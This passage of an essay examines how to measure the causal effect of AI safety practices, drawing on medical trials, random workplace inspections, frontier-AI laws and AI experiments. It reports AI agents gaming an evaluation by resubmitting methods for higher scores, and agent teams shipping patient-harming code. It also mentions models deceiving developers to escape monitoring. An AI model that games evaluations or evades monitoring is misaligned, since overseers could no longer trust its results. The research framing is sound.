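| Chance of a leak, careful and careless developers | Adopters' leak rate | Non-adopters' leak rate | Estimated cut in biosecurity incidents |
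|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 50% | 16.3% | 46.5% | 0% |
| 10% and 40% | 17.5% | 37.7% | 25% |
| 20% and 30% | 22.5% | 29.2% | 55% |
| 25% and 25% | 25% | 25% | 65% |

The estimate is correct only if carefulness affects leaks as strongly as it affects biosecurity incidents. If carefulness has no effect on leaks, the test fails to detect it and the analyst attributes the entire difference to the safeguard. A gap in leaks is therefore good evidence of selection but a poor measure of its size. Using several unrelated outcomes would help, especially if outsiders record them, since a careful company may find more of its own leaks.

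The outcome must also be one that the practice cannot affect. Berkson wrongly concluded that something other than smoking must explain why smokers died more often of almost everything, when smoking does cause many diseases. In the study Poole cites, smokers had higher death rates for 16 of 18 groups of causes. Deaths from accidents, violence and suicide were a better negative control, and smokers had slightly fewer of those, at 95 per 100,000 a year compared with 101.

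A biosecurity safeguard could also have wide effects. The engineers hired to build it may later improve the company's protection of private data, and an analyst who treated leaks as unrelated to the safeguard would then mistake one of its benefits for selection. Failures in a separate part of the company, such as a product the safeguard's team never works on, would be a safer choice.

The Future of Life Institute's grades already provide a crude test of this kind. Safety frameworks cover few of the harms that lowered companies' grades, so the correlation between the grades for frameworks and the grades for harms is a sign of selection, or of reviewers letting one grade influence the other.

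### Sham treatments

A sham treatment shows what happens to people who use something that does not work. In Coronary Drug Project results published in 1980, men who took clofibrate faithfully died at almost the same rate as men who took placebo faithfully. The drug was therefore not why faithful takers died less often than less faithful ones.

The investigators tried to recruit only reliable men. According to Murray and Hernán, everyone first spent two months on placebo, and only those who took at least 80% of their pills could join the trial. Yet *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that about a third of the men in both groups later took less than 80%. Companies screened for enthusiasm before a pilot project would probably also differ in diligence.

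A sham comparison can go wrong if people quit the real treatment and the sham for different reasons. The James Lind Library points out that patients on an active drug may stop because of side effects, while those on placebo may stop because they notice no benefit. It also cites a review of many trials in which patients who took their treatment faithfully had about 45% lower odds of dying than those who didn't, whether the treatment was a drug or a placebo. With harmful drugs, however, faithful patients had nearly three times the odds of dying, because the harm outweighed the advantage they usually have.

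In all five models that Murray and Hernán published in 2018, traits recorded at the start of the trial accounted for more than half of the reduction in the placebo group's gap. In the main model, adjusting for those traits alone cut the gap from 9.6 percentage points to 1.5. The original investigators had used similar information with little success, so a failed adjustment may only mean that the analyst used the wrong method.

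No company would knowingly adopt a sham safeguard, but some have probably done so by accident. One proposal is to look for developers that installed a safeguard and later discovered that a bug had kept it from working. Suppose such bugs are equally common among careful and careless adopters, and a working safeguard cuts every developer's risk by a quarter. Adopters with a broken safeguard would then have an incident rate of 17.5%, compared with 13.1% for adopters with a working one and 37.7% for non-adopters. The 4.4-point difference between the two groups of adopters is the effect of the safeguard, and the 20.2-point difference between non-adopters and adopters with a broken safeguard is due to selection. But careful companies would probably find the bug sooner, so the broken group would contain too many careless ones and the safeguard would look more effective than it is.

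Another proposal is for a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents to deliberately give some customers a sham version that records dangerous actions without blocking them. Customers would have to agree beforehand that they might receive either version, and their staff should not know which one they have, because people who know that nothing is blocking mistakes may take more care. Since the sham leaves users unprotected, this would be acceptable only for minor errors that are easy to reverse.

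## Laws and experiments that assign the practice

Analysts have to correct for carefulness because developers choose their own practices. If a lottery assigns the practice instead, carefulness cannot influence who adopts it. A law can have a similar effect if it requires the practice of every company above a certain revenue or from a certain date. Within a company, an engineer can train one copy of a model with the practice and another without it, so that both copies come from the same developer.

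### What a lottery does

Suppose a regulator picks 50 of the 100 developers at random to adopt the useless practice and forbids it to the rest. On average, each group contains 20 careful developers and 30 careless ones, and both have an incident rate of 28%. If the practice instead cut every developer's risk by a quarter, the rates would be 21% and 28%, and the 7-point difference would be the true effect across the industry. The regulator doesn't need to know which developers are careful, or even that carefulness matters.

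A single random draw can still divide the careful developers unevenly. The adopting group will nearly always contain between 15 and 25 of them, but at either extreme the two groups' expected rates would be 25% and 31% even though the practice does nothing. Unlike the gap from voluntary adoption, this chance gap tends to shrink as the number of developers grows. With 10,000 developers, an equally unlikely draw would produce a difference of less than one percentage point.

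With only a dozen developers, chance can seriously unbalance the groups. If five of the twelve are careful and the regulator picks six at random to adopt the practice, about one draw in four will put at least four of the careful companies in the same group. The groups' expected rates would then differ by at least 15 points even if the practice had no effect. The regulator could reduce this risk by pairing similar companies and tossing a coin within each pair, but it would need to know which companies are similar.

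### Random safety inspections

Inspectors often concentrate on workplaces with many accidents, so inspected workplaces can look dangerous even if inspections help. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that matching and regression can give highly inaccurate estimates of the effects of inspections by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). But California's safety agency also inspects some workplaces at random.

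Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces that received a random inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the others (95% interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). They found no evidence that inspections reduced employment or sales, or drove firms out of business.

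The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims, which was sensible because inspections can change what employers write down. According to the Daily Herald, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, and reports of injuries at similar plants then more than doubled. A study based on those reports would have made enforcement look harmful.

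The California study was not a pure lottery, though, because the researchers did not know which list the agency had drawn the workplaces from. They had to find a comparison group by matching on traits such as industry and region, and that group may have included workplaces that the lottery had picked but inspectors had decided not to visit. In its review, the US Department of Labor therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate, although the two groups had similar injury records and trends beforehand. Selection was still probably a much smaller problem than in the studies of safety certificates, because no company had volunteered for an inspection.

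The same team later studied a federal programme that chose workplaces for inspection by lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, mostly factories, warehouses, transport firms and nursing homes with high injury rates. Over four years, the workplaces that the lottery chose had 3% fewer injuries that kept someone off work. If inspections had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero about 7% of the time. An effect of 3% is near the bottom of the California estimate's range.

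Inspectors visited only about 80% of the workplaces chosen in the lottery, and within three years they had also visited 24% of those not chosen. The researchers nevertheless compared the workplaces by lottery result. Comparing visited workplaces with unvisited ones could have reintroduced selection, because whatever kept inspectors away from some workplaces might also have affected injuries there. To estimate the effect of an actual visit, the researchers divided the 3% by the 80% of chosen workplaces that were visited, which gives about 4%. Allowing for the 24% as well would give 3/(0.80 − 0.24), or about 5%, but this figure is rough because those visits usually came later.

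An AI regulator could also choose which companies to audit by lottery. But there are only about a dozen frontier developers, and even with 13,251 workplaces, the federal study fell just short of establishing an effect of 3%.

### Four laws that require safety practices

In a natural experiment, events outside researchers' control assign a treatment roughly at random. A new law can create one, because companies that would never have volunteered for a practice must adopt it too. Four recent laws require AI developers to adopt practices that some had adopted voluntarily.

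Three of them are American state laws with nearly identical definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the earliest law, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, have the same two thresholds.

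The European Union's AI Act has no revenue threshold. Its strictest duties apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also add other models.

| Law | Who has the main duties | What they must do | From when |
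|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework and follow it; summarise risk assessments for each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Registration from 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
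| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Test models; assess and reduce risks; report serious incidents; protect models against theft | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |

An analyst could compare developers just above a law's threshold with those just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. In California, a developer with revenue of $510 million must publish a framework and one with $490 million need not, but there is no reason to expect the richer developer's leaders to be much more cautious. If incident rates drop sharply at $500 million, the law is the most likely reason. The result would apply only to developers of about that size, so it would be weak evidence about the largest ones.

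Another advantage of the revenue threshold is that the duty to report critical incidents doesn't change at $500 million. All three state laws require every developer of a frontier model to report them, whatever its revenue. But New York and Illinois can fine only large developers for failing to report, so smaller ones may report less.

The method fails if companies can choose which side of the threshold they are on. Few would turn away customers to keep their revenue below $500 million, but a company could plan a training run that stops just short of 10^26 operations. If careless companies did this to escape the law, the companies above the threshold would be more careful on average, and carefulness would again influence which companies adopt the practice.

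An analyst could also use a law's start date in a difference-in-differences analysis, comparing the change at companies the law covers with the change at companies it does not. The legislature would have chosen the date of adoption. Companies also become subject to the American laws at different times. A frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, for example, will have to publish a framework in 2029. In Europe, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a company can have one model that must already comply and another that need not yet. But the newer model will usually be more capable, and the company may well use the same safety procedures for both.

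### The same few companies under every law

Even if a law worked very well, a comparison at the threshold could easily miss the effect. Suppose, optimistically, that six frontier developers have revenue close to the $500 million threshold. The three just below it each have a 28% yearly risk of an incident, and the three just above it each have a 14% risk because the law halves the risk. In a single year, there is a 54% chance that the three covered by the law will have at least as many incidents as the other three.

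Comparing the states won't help, because their laws apply to the same companies. New York's law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, which includes nearly any offered as a chatbot on the internet. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that New York originally defined large developers by computing power but then adopted California's revenue threshold. Identical rules are easier for companies to follow, but different rules might have left some developers subject to only one of the laws, and an analyst could have compared them with developers subject to both.

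The European law covers some companies that the American laws do not, because their models used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations or their revenue is too low for the American laws to apply. But these companies are poorer or have less capable models, and either difference could affect their incident rates. Europe also has a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply with the law. In the law's first year, the Commission promised leniency to companies that had signed the code but not yet carried out all of it. Comparing signatories with other companies would bring back the original confounding problem, since the signatories chose to sign.

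Companies may also start to comply before they have to. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2026, so companies had three months to prepare. In Illinois they have about a year and a half before the first audits. Suppose a practice halves a 28% risk, and half of the companies adopt it a year early. The average risk in the year before the law takes effect would already be 21%, so a before-and-after comparison would show a drop of 7 points instead of 14.

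Many of the companies had adopted a framework before there was any law. The California and New York legislatures both state in their laws that the major AI developers have already made frameworks an industry best practice. Suppose a framework halves a 28% risk, and nine of the twelve companies that a law covers already have one. The law would lower the average risk by 3.5 points, from 17.5% to 14%. Dividing that drop by the share of companies that changed, one quarter, would give the correct effect of 14 points, just as the inspection researchers divided by the share of workplaces that inspectors visited.

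This correction assumes that the law made no difference to the other nine. But under the state laws, a large developer must follow its own framework, and New York and Illinois can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation. A company that used to treat its framework as a statement of good intentions may now take it more seriously, or may rewrite it to promise less. The analyst would therefore be measuring the combined effect of having a framework and of legal enforcement.

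The laws also change the share of incidents that companies report. If a law halved the number of incidents but raised the share reported from 20% to 60%, reported incidents would rise by half, and the law would appear to have made AI more dangerous. States also have no mandatory reports from before the laws, so an analyst would have to compare official figures with earlier news stories.

Mandatory reports will probably be rare. Critical incidents under the state laws include a catastrophe in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage, and a loss of control that injures someone. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The states keep individual reports out of public records and will publish only anonymous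 totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Outside researchers will therefore not be able to tell whether developers with better practices had fewer incidents, unless a state gives them access to the confidential reports.

The Illinois audits may be more useful. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* reports that no other state requires them. Auditors must assess each company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority, and the company must publish the report with sensitive parts removed. The audits would provide one of the few outside measures of something close to carefulness. The first ones will come too late for analysts to adjust for carefulness in studies of frameworks, but analysts could use them in studies of practices that companies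 adopt later.

### Training one model with and without a practice

An experiment inside one company avoids most of these difficulties. If engineers make two copies of a model and train only one with a new method, the company's leadership, staff and budget are the same for both. The engineers can also test each copy thousands of times, so they don't have to wait years for enough incidents.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran experiments of this kind on ten types of bad behaviour, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users who are wrong. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invented the training methods and tried them on small open models, with about half an hour of training on a single chip for each attempt. A separate program then tested the trained model and the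 original. It reported the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (score with training − score without) / (1 − score without)

If the original model behaves well in 60% of cases and the trained one in 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined three to five tests for each behaviour so that a method had to improve on every test to score above zero. They also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

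For each of the ten behaviours, the agents found methods that reduced it, and the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The researchers then tested a leading method for each behaviour on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and it still worked. They also had an automated auditor talk to the small models for up to five turns, and the trained models behaved better than the originals for almost every behaviour and conversation length.

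Selection can distort these experiments too, but the selection is among methods rather than developers. The score of the best of roughly 150 methods will partly reflect luck, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In 26 of the 39 cases of cheating that the researchers confirmed, an agent tried to exploit this by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a higher score. Testing the best method on something new removes most of this bias, because luck on one test does not carry over to another.

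Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much more capable model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the model's score in simulated audits to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received the full alignment training, scored 72%. Both scores cover only the ten behaviours, and the researchers did not test whether the improvements last through extensive further training for other tasks.

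A developer could run similar experiments after release by randomly assigning conversations to a model with or without an extra safeguard. This would measure behaviour with real users but, like using a sham safeguard, would be suitable only where the possible errors are minor.

### Testing before and after safeguards

Outsiders could learn more about the effect of safeguards if companies published test results from before and after they added them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that every company do this and that government institutes be able to test the unprotected models themselves. They reviewed company reports in 2025 and found that most companies published only one of the two kinds of result.

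Their reason is that a model can look safe because it has good safeguards or because it lacks the knowledge to be dangerous. They tested four models that were prominent at the time. GPT-4o and o1, both from OpenAI, answered 70% to 75% of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry correctly, compared with 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 looked similar on this second test, although o1 had shown much more knowledge of potentially dangerous chemistry on the first.

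Bowen and colleagues had no access to the unprotected models, so they had to use the chemistry questions as a substitute. To measure what safeguards achieve, a company would have to give the same test to the same model with and without them. Suppose two companies' finished models both help with 10% of dangerous requests:

| Company | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Effect of the safeguards |
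|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | −70 points |
| B | 15% | 10% | −5 points |

A comparison of the finished models would show no difference between the two sets of safeguards, even though A's prevent far more harm. If B's next model is more capable, its weak safeguards may no longer be enough. The difference in the last column would still combine the effects of all the safeguards the company had added, so an engineer would have to remove them one at a time to find out which one was responsible.

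Companies would also have to agree on the tests in advance. If each company could choose which results to publish, it would report the safeguards and tests that made it look best.

### Assigning an organisation to AI agents

Researchers cannot rerun a company's history with a different management structure, but they can give teams of AI agents different structures and have each team do the same job repeatedly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues did this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) to find out why a team of agents may behave less safely than a single agent based on the same model.

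In the main experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below about $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The test set contained 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 patients to meet the safety goal. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

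The standard team had one manager and eight coders. The manager divided the work into eight parts, and the coders could not talk to one another. The researchers ran about 30 trials for each combination of structure and model, using five Claude models. On average across the models, the standard team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's did. The table shows how many percentage points each alternative gained over the standard team:

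| Structure | Gain over the standard team | Gain after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a written safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with both a safety lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and was allowed to change any part of it. The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work. The gain from the group chat could be due to chance. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

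The last column is part of an attempt to explain the gains. Another model read the records of each trial and noted whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Agents in the standard team did these things less often, apparently because each focused only on its own part. When Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for the three behaviours, most of the safety lead's advantage disappeared, but the document's advantage barely shrank. They conclude that the lead works by making someone responsible, and that the document makes the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program.

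The researchers assigned the structures, so the gains in the middle column are causal effects. Their explanation is less certain, because the researchers did not assign the testing, noticing and fixing. Trials in which an agent tested the whole program may have differed in other ways from trials in which none did. An experiment that ordered some teams to test the program and forbade others to do so would check part of the explanation for the gains.

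The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the standard team scored 59 points lower than a single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. This 58-point range is much larger than the average gain from any of the alternative structures. A developer using Sonnet 4.6 for this task would have gained almost nothing by reorganising its agents.

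The pattern was different on another task, in which agents built a news article recommender and had to choose between popularity and accuracy. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. Combining a safety lead with a document brought most of the models close to the single agent's level, but the team using Opus 4.6 remained 8 points below it. Even a developer that knows how a structure works with its own model on one task cannot safely predict how it will work on another task.

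The number of trials can therefore give a false sense of precision. About 150 trials of each structure are enough to measure its average effect on these five models. But all five come from one company, so the study has only five closely related cases for predicting the effect on other developers' models.

Its results are also only suggestive about human organisations. Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on people, including studies of bystanders in emergencies and the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. But a human safety officer may have to worry about promotion or annoying colleagues, which were not factors in the experiment. The results apply more directly to a company that uses teams of agents in its own work. Such a company could repeat the experiment with the models and tasks it uses.

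### From one developer to another

An experiment can correctly measure a practice's effect at one developer and still mispredict its effect at another that copies it. Suppose a careful developer runs an experiment and finds that a training method cuts the rate of some failure from 20% to 5%. A careless developer uses the same method but prepares the training data badly and doesn't repeat the procedure when it updates its model, so its rate falls only from 20% to 16%. The careful developer's experiment has no confounding, but the 15-point reduction it found is almost four times the careless developer's 4-point reduction.

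If these two results are typical of their types, the average reduction across the 100 developers would be 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 4 = 8.4 points. The average would be about 4.8 points among the 52 non-adopters, the mostly careless companies that a mandate would affect. Careful companies are probably also more likely to run such experiments and publish the results, so the published effects may be larger than the effects in the rest of the industry.

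Some practices should be easier to transfer than others. Every method in the study by Chen and colleagues is a self-contained program with a written description, so another company would need little skill to run it. But someone still has to choose good tests. When the agents tried to improve a model's score on only one test, the improvement did not generalise, and a company in a hurry might use only one. Monitoring depends even more on the staff, because they have to read the warnings for it to be of much use.

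The most direct check is for a less careful developer to repeat the experiment. Its staff should use their own data and only the written instructions, since help from the original team would hide problems that other companies will have. Outsiders should randomly choose which of the developer's models receive the practice and measure the results. Such a developer is hard to find because a company that volunteers for a replication is probably more careful than one that refuses. A regulator or a large customer might therefore have to require the replication, for example after a company has broken its own safety rules.

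A review board that can stop a launch is harder to test because a company has only one board, which makes few important decisions a year. The company could randomly choose which minor product updates the board reviews, then compare how many faults users find in the reviewed and unreviewed updates. This would not show how the board behaves when a delay would cost a lot of money, which is when a careless company is most likely to overrule it.

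For practices that individual teams can adopt, such as a safety lead or a checklist, a company can use a staggered roll-out. Every team eventually gets the practice, but a lottery decides the order. Suppose a company has 24 teams and introduces a checklist to six of them each quarter:

| Quarter | Teams with the checklist | Teams still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
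| 4 | 18 | 6 |
| 5 | 24 | 0 |

In the second, third and fourth quarters, the company can compare teams that have the checklist with teams still waiting for it. A new model or a new chief executive will affect both groups, so it should not bias the comparison. If each team averages two minor incidents a quarter without the checklist, the company would detect a halving of the rate nearly nine times out of ten, but it would miss a 25% reduction about two times out of three. These odds would be worse if some teams started with more risk than others or if one incident led to another.

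Engineers who are still waiting for the checklist may also borrow it from colleagues on teams that have it, which would make its effect look smaller. Companies could limit this by assigning the checklist by department instead of by team, but they would then have fewer units to compare.

A staggered roll-out also holds carefulness constant only within one company. A checklist might work in all 24 teams because the company's managers insist that people use it, and fail at a company whose managers do not. To measure how much the result depends on carefulness, several developers, including some with poor safety records, would have to run the same roll-out.
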